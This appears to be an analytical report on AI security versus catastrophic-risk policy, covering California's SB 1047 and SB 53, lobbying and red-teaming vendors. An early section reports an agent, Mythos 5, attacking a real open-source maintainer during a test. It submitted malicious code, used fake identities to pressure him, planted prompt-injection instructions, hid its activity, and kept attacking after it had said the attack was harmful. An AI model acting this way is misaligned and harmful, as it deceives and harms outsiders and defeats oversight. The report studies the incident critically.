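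The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published one set of results on 1 December 2026 from its cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that models try to break into. Its earlier ranges contained a deliberate weakness, but its hardest one, Zero Energy, does not. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI spent five months on Zero Energy and built it with a security firm, and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

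| Model (all from OpenAI) | Result on Zero Energy | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed every attempt | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | Solved in all 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Solved in all 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The two successful models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen models do this on its ranges before. In April, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), a model had completed AISI's simulation of a small, weakly defended network for the first time. The two models' test was easier than a real attack in some respects, because AISI had switched off their cyber safeguards, a setup error gave them extra access at the start, and nobody was defending the network.

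In these tests, GPT-6.2 Astra could break into a network when someone asked it to, which a database can't do. It was still a tool in the sense that a person chose the target, but it supplied the skill as well as the speed. The result also matters for the dispute about where to regulate, because AISI found the ability in the model itself, before any business had built a product on it.

AISI also ran a hacking challenge 122 times across seven models in July 2026, with internet access on and the developers' cyber filters off. In ten runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 such actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs.

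In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone, but its instructions didn't rule out contact with outsiders, and in some runs they contained an error that made the task look impossible by legitimate means.

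An obvious explanation is that the model took the whole thing for a simulation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this for AISI. On long tasks, an agent periodically condenses its past work into a summary and continues from there. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and edited it, adding up to 16 pieces of information that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise or that the agent was on the real internet. They then did two things with each version:

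- They let the model resume the task for up to 50 turns, with another program simulating the internet.
- They separately asked the model whether attacking the maintainer was in scope and would harm a real person.

After about four edits, on average, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. Yet when it resumed the task, it kept attacking in every sample, even with all 16 edits. After the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. Six of the seven models compared frequently attacked in situations where, if asked, they answered that attacking would hurt real people. The size of this gap between answers and actions depended on how the question was worded. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of a gap in just three models.

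The exception was Opus 5.5, a newer Anthropic model, which produced no attacks to analyse. The researchers suspect this is partly because its reasoning more often mentioned that someone might be testing its alignment.

Midha was partly right about the methods. Fake accounts and malicious code are not new, and the agent's attempt to plant instructions for other people's coding assistants was prompt injection, which vendors already sell filters against. But he proposed pursuing malicious users, and there were none in this incident. The testers wanted the agent to attack a simulated network, but it targeted a member of the public.

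These events are rare among the records that Anthropic has searched. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other cases in which Claude models got into outsiders' systems during tests, after a misconfiguration connected them to the internet. A search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as serious. Anthropic sells the models, so it has an interest in finding few incidents, and AISI has some interest in finding dangers because that is its job. AISI's account is easier to trust because it published its run counts and its own mistakes, and because GitHub, which hosted the code, confirmed that the agents had broken its rules.

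Nobody died in these incidents, and they don't establish that a model could cause mass casualties, but they contradict the claim that the concerns are "entirely non-existent". A system acting against its operators' intent is one of the two routes to catastrophe in the usual definition, and people have now observed this on a small scale. AISI describes deception in pursuit of a goal as something that "until recently, had been largely theoretical". Misaligned behaviour now meets Webster's test, because people have seen it and can run experiments on it.

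How much evidence a warning needs also depends on what is at stake. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to a *Nature* editorial that called for less talk of "AI doomsday", defends the ordinary risk-management rule that the worse a possible failure is, the less likely it must be before we can safely ignore it. So calling a catastrophe "highly unlikely" is not enough to dismiss it, and Midha would have needed to say how unlikely it is. Under the same rule, people who warn of catastrophe need some basis for thinking that the chance isn't negligible.

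The AISI incident also provides the best evidence for Midha's emphasis on security. The worst attempt failed because a human reviewed the code and a suspicious member of the public opened it in an isolated environment. AISI afterwards advised organisations to get the basics of cyber security right. Even someone who cares only about misaligned AI has good reason to want those defences.

### Whether one worry crowds out the other

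*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the third premise into steps. For example, talk of existential risk distracts from present harms through hype only if hype and investment have risen, the talk caused the rise, and the rise drew effort away from present harms. The second step is doubtful, because a simpler explanation is that ChatGPT caused the investment, which then caused the worry. The third step needs separate evidence.

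Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether the talk distracts individual people. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total:

- Study 1, in February 2024, had 3,000 Americans.
- Study 2, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons.
- Study 3 had 4,800 Americans and began on 13 June, six days before a16z published Midha's interview.

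Participants read five headlines with their opening lines, except for a control group that read none. One group read about existential risks, another about immediate risks such as bias and misinformation, and a third about benefits. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that differences in tone wouldn't affect the results. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later studies, they also rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant it would be.

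The existential headlines made people more worried about existential risks. Ratings of AI's capability to cause them rose by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in Study 1 and by 0.25 in Study 3. If worry about catastrophe crowds out other worries, the same group's ratings of immediate risks should have fallen.

| Immediate risks, as rated after existential headlines | Study | Scale | Change from control | Adjusted p-value |
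|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact if they happen | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact if they happen | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, and the adjustment allows for the number of hypotheses the researchers tested. By convention, a value below 0.05 counts as evidence of an effect. Six of the seven changes are increases, but only one is clearly distinguishable from zero. The fall in perceived impact in Study 2 is what the crowding-out premise predicts, but it narrowly misses the threshold and didn't reappear in the larger Study 3. The paper's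 title is therefore a little firmer than its results, which Hoes and Gilardi call mixed on this point.

The experiments are good evidence against the idea that people have a fixed amount of worry. But they measured opinions after one brief exposure, and Midha was complaining about legislators. A committee has limited hearing days and a grant programme has a limited budget, so competition between concerns is more plausible there than in a news reader's mind. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the research, likewise accepts that the result counts against distraction in individuals but regards the effects on funding, expertise and regulators' attention as open. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms harder to see.

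Even if attention is scarce, it doesn't follow that catastrophic risk should get less of it. A researcher who thinks catastrophe is the larger danger could use the same premise to object to time spent on prompt injection. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, a House of Lords committee thought that fears for human existence were exaggerated and mustn't distract policymakers from nearer security risks such as cyber-attacks and terrorist content, but that catastrophic risks could not be ruled out. This ranking is a more careful version of Midha's position, and it leaves room for some work on both kinds of risk.

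### Who has a red team

Webster's remark about five laboratories was a rough estimate of specialised teams, and it quickly became outdated. AISI tests frontier models for the British government, and private firms test them too. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, for example, describes hacking tests in which that model solved 86 of 226 challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Businesses that only want to test their own chatbots can choose from many tools, some of them free, partly thanks to Promptfoo.

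His underlying point is still good. A laboratory can test its model thoroughly without knowing that an airline will connect the model to a refunds system, and the airline needs to know whether a customer can talk the chatbot into a free ticket. Someone has to test each application in its own setting, and a handful of laboratories could never do all of this testing.

Testing the underlying model is harder to open to outsiders. AISI could switch off the developers' filters because the developers treat it as a trusted partner, and Irregular worked with OpenAI. An outsider would have had neither advantage, even with excellent free software. For closed models, the scarce resource is access, which only the developer can grant, though a law could require it. If the complaint is that most people are "left in the dark", model-level regulation that made developers open their models to outside testers,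 or publish their findings, would address it directly.

### The same argument from people with no tools to sell

Before a16z did, researchers who study the social effects of AI were arguing for putting present harms first. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on catastrophic risk, published an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. The letter cited a well-known paper about the dangers of large language models, informally called "Stochastic Parrots". Timnit Gebru and three of her co-authors on that paper replied through the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which Gebru had founded.

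DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* describes the harms as "real and present" and attributes them to the people and companies that deploy automated systems. Its four writers agreed with some recommendations in the letter calling for an AI pause, such as watermarks for synthetic media, but thought that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them (quoted in Fox Business, *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*). In *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype* (August 2023), Alex Hanna, DAIR's director of research, called for regulation based on science that investigates real harms.

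The researchers (Gebru, Bender and colleagues, 2023) and a16z both want attention on harms that people can see now, and both regard talk of existential risk as a distraction. But they differ on which harms matter and who should be responsible for them.

| | Midha and Webster, 2024 | Gebru and colleagues, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Present harms | Phishing, deepfakes, misinformation, security faults in deployed products | Exploited workers, data taken without consent, synthetic media, concentrated power |
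| Remedy | Open-source tools and better defences | Transparency, accountability, protection for workers |
| Duties on those who build models | No liability for the model itself | Disclose training data and model design; answer for what the system produces |
| Possible interest | A venture investor and a vendor | No tools to sell, but a research agenda that competes for attention |

The last row needs a qualification. *Evaluating the Social Impact of Generative AI Systems in Systems and Society* (Solaiman, Talat and colleagues, 2023) lists Margaret Mitchell, another of the four, as working at Hugging Face that June. The company hosts open models, so it has a commercial interest in how governments treat them. But the statement asks for duties on model builders, which would not obviously help that business.

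Some critics of the catastrophic framing also suspected commercial motives. Free Press' *Digital-Justice and Human-Rights Experts from Across the Globe Raise Concerns* (2023) describes a May 2023 letter in which sixteen experts complained that "tech CEOs and their public relations departments" had defined coverage of technology's risks. So people have suspected the catastrophic framing of advertising how powerful the products are, and the present-harms framing of sparing their makers from regulation.

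Some people who cared about present harms also wanted attention paid to future risks. VentureBeat reported that Alondra Nelson, who had served in the Biden administration, cited a working group at the Institute for Advanced Study that wanted urgent attention for both present harms and "uncertain hazards and risks on the horizon". Gebru and Nelson signed the same public statement on AI harms.

People with no tools to sell also wanted present harms to come first, so a financial stake can't fully explain the view. Webster may well have held it before he had a company. The 2026 findings count against the researchers' dismissal of loss of control as much as against Midha's.

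A financial stake could matter more to the choice of remedy. Rules on applications put duties on the many businesses that deploy AI, which also buy red-teaming software. Exempting models from liability would protect developers such as Mistral. Midha may sincerely have thought both policies best, and his objections to the bill deserve answers whatever he owned. But Gebru and colleagues started from the same concern for present harms and concluded that the companies building the models should be accountable for them. That concern therefore can't by itself justify "zero liability at the model layer".

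## The dispute over California's SB 1047

SB 1047 is a useful case for testing whether lobbying changed a bill, because the California legislature published successive versions and we can compare what people claimed about the bill with its wording at the time. Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced it in February 2024. The Senate passed an early version in May by 32 votes to 1, both houses passed the final version in late August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

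### What the final version required

The version that went to Newsom, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), applied to "covered models". These were models whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and used computing power that cost more than $100 million at market prices. The term also included models made by fine-tuning a covered model (training it further on new data) with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million. No known model had reached the 10^26 threshold. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an official analysis from June, estimated that the most advanced models had used about a tenth of that.

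The bill dealt only with "critical harms", which it defined as:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure;
- harm on the same scale from a model that acts with limited human oversight and does something that would be a crime if a person did it;
- other harms of comparable severity.

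A chatbot that leaked customer records would not have qualified, and neither would biased hiring software.

SB 1047 would have required developers, before training a covered model, to protect it against theft and misuse, make sure they could shut it down, and write a safety plan describing their tests. Before release, they would have had to assess whether the model could cause a critical harm, and keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. They could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. They would also have had to hire an independent auditor every year from 2026 and report safety incidents to the state's Attorney General within 72 hours.

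If a violation caused death, injury or property damage, or created an imminent threat to public safety, the Attorney General could seek damages and a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or up to 30% for later violations. For a model that took $100 million of computing power to train, the maximum penalty was $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one.

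### How the amendments changed it

Many of the arguments about SB 1047 were about clauses that later changed. This table compares three versions.

| Provision | 5 June 2024 | Committee version, 18 June | Final version, 28–29 August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety standard | "Reasonable assurance" that the model is not hazardous, or that safeguards will prevent harm | "Reasonable assurance" against unreasonable risk | "Reasonable care" to avoid unreasonable risk |
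| Exemption before training | Yes, if the developer judges that the model will not be hazardous | None | None |
| When a fine-tuned copy counts as a new model | Above 25% of the original computing power | From 3 × 10^25 operations | From 3 × 10^25 operations, if the cost exceeds $10 million |
| Shutdown | Copies on machines that the developer or a computing-cluster operator controls | The covered model, plus modified copies that the developer controls | Only models and copies that the developer controls |
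| Outside audits | "As appropriate" | Certificate needed before release, from 2028 | Every year, from 2026 |
| Yearly statement of compliance | Under penalty of perjury | Under penalty of perjury | Signed by a senior officer, with no perjury clause |

The exemption in the 5 June version let a developer avoid most of the bill's duties by determining, before training, that its model would have no hazardous capabilities. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet. The privacy committee agreed that this put developers in an impossible position and removed the exemption. This made the bill stricter, because every developer of a covered model now had to do the safety work. The committee also made outside audits compulsory. Wiener accepted its amendments at the hearing, according to a CalMatters transcript.

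The later changes mostly favoured developers. The overview of them by Calvin, in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, describes them as a response to industry, academics and the open-source community. Nathan Calvin worked for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's three co-sponsors. (In California a sponsor is an outside group that proposes or champions a bill, while the legislator who carries it is its author.)

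### Jail for developers

Y Combinator, which funds and advises start-ups, organised an open letter against the bill in June. More than 140 companies signed it, according to ITPro's *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation*. The letter warned that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software".

The bill included a criminal penalty at that point, because developers had to certify their compliance under penalty of perjury. But perjury means knowingly making a false statement under oath. Wiener (2024), in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, replied on 1 July that a good-faith mistake or a wrong prediction about a model is not perjury. If a company certified that its tests had found no way to build a weapon with its model, and a user later found one, the company would have committed no crime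 as long as its statement about the tests was true. If the company had found the danger in testing and hidden it, its officers could have faced charges.

The introduction to the a16z interview with Midha correctly warned of jail for "misrepresenting a model's capabilities". Midha went further, saying that no rational founder would risk "jail time" just to advance the technology.

The better objection was that the clause might frighten honest people. In its reply to Wiener on 2 August, Andreessen Horowitz (2024) wrote that company officers would have to swear to estimates of how much harm a model might do and how likely its safeguards were to fail. It argued that lawyers would tell them to list every conceivable danger, which would make the statements useless to the state. *California's Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk* adds that leading researchers disagree about which protections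 are "appropriate", so a developer could hardly be sure it had complied. Neither point makes Y Combinator's sentence true, but together they are a decent argument for removing the clause, which the legislature did in August.

In *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*, the technology trade group Chamber of Progress described a hypothetical attacker who writes all the malicious code for an attack on a power plant and uses a model only to polish the email that delivers it. The group suggested that the model's developer might then face an investigation for perjury. However, prosecutors would need evidence that the developer had lied in its certification to the state, because the email is not a statement by the developer. The bill's final version also covered cyberattacks only if a model carried them out or gave "precise instructions" for them, which would probably exclude a polished email.

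### Proof that a model can do no harm

Midha said that developers would have to prove that their models "can't possibly be used" for the listed harms. A June coalition letter published by the International Center for Law & Economics (2024) similarly claimed that developers would have to "guarantee" against misuse before training began. Both described an optional exemption as a requirement. A developer that couldn't give the assurance could still train its model, but it had to follow the rules on safeguards and testing.

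The bill required "reasonable assurance", which it defined as less than full or practical certainty. This was still a demanding standard on 5 June, because a developer claiming the exemption needed reasonable assurance that its model would not "come close" to having a hazardous capability. Andreessen Horowitz complained that the definition did not specify what level of assurance short of certainty was enough. The legislature replaced the phrase with "reasonable care", which courts already apply in negligence cases, and listed factors to consider, such as how a developer's safety plan compared with those of its peers.

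The National Venture Capital Association (NVCA, 2024) also exaggerated the bill's scope. In its letter of 6 August, it described the bill as targeting models that result in "any kind of foreseeable harm", but the bill covered only harms on the scale of a mass-casualty attack or half a billion dollars of damage.

### The end of open source

A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can't recall copies others have downloaded. If the law had required it to switch off every copy, publishing the weights would have been impossible. Wiener answered that the shutdown duty covered only models within the developer's control, and said a recent amendment made this "crystal clear".

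The 5 June version of SB 1047 limited shutdown to machines controlled by the developer or a computing-cluster operator, and it excluded copies distributed under a standard open licence. To simplify the wording, the committee amended the bill, replacing these limits with a list that included "a covered model" without specifying whose. In its analysis, the committee nonetheless assured open-source developers that the models they downloaded would contain no kill switch. Andreessen Horowitz noticed the mismatch in August, and it was right about the wording. The final version added the words "controlled by a developer".

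A harder problem was that the developer remained responsible for modified copies of its model until somebody else had fine-tuned one with 3 × 10^25 operations. The committee doubted that developers could manage this. It cited an unofficial figure of 13 trillion tokens (fragments of text) for the original training of GPT-4, and OpenAI's advice that fine-tuning starts to change a model's behaviour after 50 to 100 examples. Those examples contain about 200,000 tokens, or one 65-millionth of the original training figure. Somebody could therefore strip out a model's safeguards with very little computation, long before responsibility passed to them.

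The bill's final version required only reasonable care, and its definition of a modified copy may have left out copies fine-tuned for less than $10 million, apparently because of a drafting mistake. A cautious company might still have withheld the weights of a covered model. This would have affected very few models, so Midha's prediction that American open-source research would be "completely crushed" was far too strong. But start-ups that build on free models from companies like Meta had reason to worry that those companies would stop releasing new models for free.

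### Burdens on start-ups

Wiener's main answer to the start-ups was that a company had no duties until it spent $100 million training a model. Andreessen Horowitz replied that start-ups routinely exceed that figure, but its evidence was that several had raised more than $100 million from investors. A company can spend that money on salaries, data and several smaller models, and it would have a covered model only if it spent $100 million on the computing power to train a single model.

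Midha had also asked whether the $100 million included researchers' salaries and the cost of data. It did not, because the June wording already counted only computing power at cloud prices. It was less clear whether failed training runs counted.

Andreessen Horowitz made two further mistakes about the bill's scope. It counted three existing models above 3 × 10^25 operations, but that threshold applied only to fine-tuning a covered model, and no covered model existed. It also claimed that anyone who modified a covered model in any way would be subject to the bill. The bill placed duties only on the "developer", defined as whoever did the original training or a very large amount of fine-tuning, so a start-up that adapted a covered model for dentists would have had no duties.

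It was correct on one point. In August, the fine-tuning threshold had no minimum cost, despite Wiener's claim that the bill covered only models costing over $100 million. If 10^26 operations cost $100 million, then the threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations would cost about $30 million, and less as computing gets cheaper. The final version added a $10 million minimum.

Wiener also overstated how narrow the liability was. He wrote that the Attorney General could sue only if a catastrophe occurred, but the June version also allowed suits over an imminent threat to public safety. He also assured founders that companies would gain nothing by leaving the state, because the bill applied to any developer doing business in California. Andreessen Horowitz pointed out that the bill contained no such condition, and the final version didn't add one.

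Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024), published two days before the veto, says opponents misrepresented four things: the required level of confidence in a model's safety, the meaning of perjury, the scope of the kill switch, and which developers the bill covered. The record fully supports Brookings on the first two. Opponents also exaggerated the last two, but the bill's loose drafting gave those claims some basis.

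### The trouble with a computing threshold

Midha's objection that a computing threshold would soon go out of date is stronger than his other claims, because better training methods let developers reach the same ability with less computing power. The committee conceded that a model trained with 10^25 operations might one day be able to cause a critical harm, and that one trained with 10^26 might be harmless. The European Union's AI Act uses 10^25 as its threshold. From 2027, the bill would have let a state agency change the number of operations in its own threshold, with a new board's approval.

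But the agency could not have changed the $100 million minimum. If training a model that can help a novice make a pathogen cost $160 million in 2025, and the cost halved each year, then by 2028 another company could train an equally dangerous model for $20 million and have no duties under the bill. With this minimum, the threshold was more likely to miss dangerous models that had become cheap to train than to gradually cover small companies, as Midha feared.

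The threshold did have a practical advantage because a developer can estimate its computing bill before training starts, when nobody can yet measure the model's dangerous abilities. A rule based on tested abilities would be more accurate, but it could apply to a model only after training and testing.

### Who supported and who opposed it

The June committee analysis lists the organisations that had registered a position.

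| Position | Organisations listed | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Support | 39, including three co-sponsors | Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice, Redwood Research, a state council of the service workers' union |
| Support if amended | 2 | Electronic Frontier Foundation, Oakland Privacy |
| Oppose unless amended | 2 | BSA (a software trade group), California Life Sciences |
| Oppose | 19 | California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet, Chamber of Progress |

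SB 1047's supporters included many AI safety research groups and a few start-ups and venture firms. Its opponents were almost all trade associations. OpenAI, Google and Meta are not listed by name, but *California's AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry* (Lovely, 2024) reports that all three belonged to the trade association TechNet, as did Anthropic.

None of the security vendors discussed so far (Lakera, CalypsoAI, Promptfoo and Cisco) is on either side of the list. They were not prominent in the dispute, though some may have written to legislators later in the summer or let a trade association speak for them.

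More opponents came forward in August, including OpenAI, which told Wiener that serious AI risks were matters of national security and belonged with the federal government. OpenAI accepted that the risks were serious and used the word "security" to argue that a state shouldn't regulate them, whereas a16z had used it to move attention from catastrophes to present-day attacks.

Representative Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, objected in a letter to Wiener on 7 August that the bill leaned heavily towards "hypothetical existential risks". Lovely notes that she had taken hundreds of thousands of dollars from large technology companies and venture capital, and that her daughter worked for Google's legal team. He also accuses opponents of raising extinction to distract from the bill's provisions. That accusation is hard to sustain because the committee's analysis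 recommended the bill as a response to loss of control "potentially resulting in human extinction".

Anthropic offered to support the bill in return for amendments, chiefly that developers should choose their own safety practices and share liability if a poor plan contributed to a catastrophe. Wiener adopted several of its suggestions, and Fortune (2024) reported that the company then became more supportive. The trade groups did not become more supportive, and the California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert* (2024), written after the August amendments, told legislators that no amount of clarification could repair the bill.

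### Fei-Fei Li's article

Fei-Fei Li, an AI researcher whose admirers call her the "godmother of AI", wrote against SB 1047 in Fortune that summer. She predicted that the bill's kill switch would "devastate the open-source community". Lovely reported on 15 August that a16z had recently backed her start-up, which investors valued at about $1 billion, and that the article did not disclose the investment.

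Readers should have been told that a16z had invested in Li's company, because a16z was leading the campaign against the bill and Li was repeating one of its main arguments. The omission isn't evidence about her motives. She may have believed the argument before she met any investor, and the shutdown clause did have a gap in it until the August amendments. But readers who took her for an independent academic would have given her opinion more weight than a16z's, and they needed to know about the investment to judge whether it deserved that weight.

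In *Lies and deception*, Lovely traces how Representative Nancy Pelosi cited Li and several members of Congress as reasons for opposing the bill, and how OpenAI then cited Pelosi and those members in its letter. A legislator reading all their statements might have counted four independent judgments, even though the later ones rested partly on the earlier ones. Lovely is a strong critic of a16z and calls its statements lies where "exaggerations" would sometimes be fairer, but readers can check these citations themselves.

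### Dan Hendrycks and Gray Swan

The most specific accusation of self-interest in the dispute was against Dan Hendrycks, who supported the bill. He directed the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that had received about $10 million from Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder. After Wiener contacted the centre about regulating AI, it set up the Center for AI Safety Action Fund to work on policy, and the fund co-sponsored SB 1047. Hendrycks explained and defended the bill online and testified for it on 2 July.

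Hendrycks had also co-founded a vendor called Gray Swan. It launched publicly in mid-July with two products, including Shade, which tests models for weaknesses. Within days Pirate Wires, an online publication that covers technology and politics, accused him of a conflict of interest. It argued that the bill would force developers to pay for safety work, and that Gray Swan could sell them the tools and set the standards.

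Hendrycks replied that the bill's auditors would work like an accounting firm, checking whether a company had done what it promised without judging how good its tests were. He added that Gray Swan had no plan to offer such audits. Pirate Wires answered that a company facing an audit would still need test results, which a tool like Shade could supply.

On 25 July Gray Swan (2024) announced that it held no position on SB 1047 and would not become an auditing company. It also announced that Hendrycks would give up his entire financial stake, "to avoid even the appearance of a financial conflict", and stay on as an unpaid adviser.

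Pirate Wires had a reasonable case about the incentive. The bill required developers to test their models as well as hire auditors, so it could have brought customers to Gray Swan even if the company never audited anyone. Hendrycks's account of the audits was only partly right. The final version of the bill required auditors to assess compliance and internal controls, but compliance included taking reasonable care in testing, which an auditor could hardly assess without forming some view of the tests.

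The case for influence was weaker. Pirate Wires claimed that the Action Fund wrote the bill "in all but name". But in a podcast that Pirate Wires quoted, Calvin said that the fund gave technical advice and that Wiener's office decided what went into the bill. The June committee amendments added the compulsory audits, which mattered most to the accusation. Hendrycks had also been warning about extinction well before the bill existed.

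Selling his stake removed the direct financial conflict, but he still had a professional interest in the bill because his organisation's reputation and fundraising depend on people taking catastrophic risk seriously. Gray Swan still had an interest in gaining new customers.

### Which lobbying changed the text

Applying the same three questions to each side gives an uneven picture.

| Actor | Stake | Act | What followed |
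|---|---|---|---|
| California Chamber of Commerce | Members who might face new costs | Wrote for a coalition of trade groups | The committee quoted its objection and removed the exemption |
| a16z | Funds holding nearly 100 AI companies | Gave interviews and wrote letters | The legislature changed five things it had criticised |
| Anthropic | A likely developer of covered models | Offered support in return for changes | Wiener adopted several |
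| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | Its mission and donors, and the Gray Swan stake of Hendrycks until July | Co-sponsored the bill and advised on it | Both houses passed the bill |
| Security vendors | Possible new customers | None on the June list | Nothing visible |

Five changes to the bill match a16z's letter of 2 August: the removal of the perjury clause, a fix to the shutdown wording, a minimum cost for fine-tuning, the switch to "reasonable care", and an exemption that kept safety plans and audit reports out of public-records requests. But the bill might well have changed in the same ways without a16z. Y Combinator had attacked the perjury clause in June, the Chamber of Commerce had criticised the shutdown rules, and Anthropic was negotiating at the same time.

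The five changes made the bill's duties lighter or clearer, but none moved it towards "AI security" in Midha's sense. The bill still dealt with mass casualties and still applied to the companies that trained the models.

### The veto and what replaced the bill

Newsom's veto highlighted concerns about which models the bill covered, according to the law firm Foley & Lardner (2024). His veto message objected that SB 1047 singled out the largest and most expensive models when smaller ones might prove just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a system was operating in a high-risk setting. The second objection resembles the Chamber of Commerce's complaint in June that the bill regulated the technology instead of its high-risk applications. The objection about smaller models runs counter to a16z's worry that the bill would cover too many companies. Newsom also rejected the idea that California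 should wait for a catastrophe before acting.

So at least one of the opponents' arguments appeared among the governor's reasons. The evidence that they influenced him goes no further than that. By September he had also heard from OpenAI, Pelosi and the trade associations, and he could have come up with the objection to computing thresholds on his own.

Kohler and Klaus (2024), in *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance*, advised supporters of regulation to apply the lessons of the defeat to their next attempt. Newsom convened a group of experts, which reported in June 2025, and Wiener based a new bill, SB 53, on its recommendations. SB 53 became law that year and took effect in January 2026. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, in *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), described the bill as "much narrower than its predecessor".

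| | SB 1047, final version | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Who has duties | Developers of models above 10^26 operations and $100 million | Developers above 10^26 operations, with most duties only for those with over $500 million in annual revenue |
| Harm covered | Mass casualties or $500 million of damage | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion of damage |
| Published safety plan | Required | Required |
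| Release of an unreasonably risky model | Forbidden | Not forbidden |
| Ability to shut the model down | Required | Not required |
| Independent audit | Every year | None |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk |
| Penalty | Up to 10% of computing cost, then 30% | Up to $1 million |

SB 53 also kept the whistleblower protections. An earlier draft had required audits from 2030 and allowed penalties of up to $10 million, but legislators cut both to meet opponents' concerns. Anthropic supported the amended bill. The Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group still opposed it, while the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet asked for further changes.

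Senator Scott Wiener's office presented SB 53 as turning promises that companies had already made into a "level playing field". The law suits developers that already test their models, because their rivals must now at least explain publicly what they do. It was a defeat for companies that sell audits, because developers must describe how they use outside evaluators but don't have to hire any.

Opponents of SB 1047 therefore weakened the duties considerably but did little to change what they covered. Despite Midha's objections, California's law addresses only catastrophic risk and applies to the companies that train models.

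SB 53's weaker duties affect what the state finds out. SB 1047 would have required developers to report a model acting on its own, rather than at a user's request, if this demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. SB 53 generally requires a report only when someone has died or been hurt, a catastrophic risk has caused harm, or a model has deceived its own developer in a way that reveals much greater danger. The attack by Mythos 5 in the British test of July 2026 deceived an outsider and caused no known harm, so a developer would probably not have to disclose a similar incident in California in any report to the state.

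## Where the money comes from: venture capital and philanthropy

Security vendors were almost absent from the fight over SB 1047, but a16z, which invests in them, led the opposition. Promptfoo, whose founder appeared on a16z's podcast, is a useful example of what such an investor stands to gain, because it has already gone from first funding to a sale.

### Promptfoo, from seed round to sale

Start-ups usually raise venture money in stages, and investors receive shares at each one. A seed round funds a first product, a Series A round funds building a business around it, and later rounds are called Series B, Series C and so on.

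a16z backed Promptfoo at the seed stage. In July 2025 the company raised an $18.4 million Series A at a reported valuation of $86 million, according to Kovacs, in *OpenAI to Acquire AI Security Startup Promptfoo*, who puts its total funding at just over $23 million. It had therefore raised only about $5 million before then. If the valuation includes the new money, the Series A investors got about 21% of the company.

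On 9 March 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it had agreed to buy Promptfoo, and said that more than a quarter of Fortune 500 companies used Promptfoo's tools. OpenAI planned to build the tools into Frontier, its platform for businesses that run AI agents, to test for prompt injection, jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its guardrails), data leaks, misuse of tools, and agents that break company policy. A business would want to find these faults in its own application, and they match what Webster meant by "practical security considerations".

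The sale fits poorly with his other theme, that a few big laboratories had red teams while everyone else was in the dark. One of those laboratories is now buying the tool he built for everyone else. OpenAI promised to keep developing the open-source version, and anyone can inspect that code. But a bank that uses Promptfoo to compare OpenAI's model with a competitor's would be relying on software owned by one of the two companies it is testing.

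### An investor on both sides

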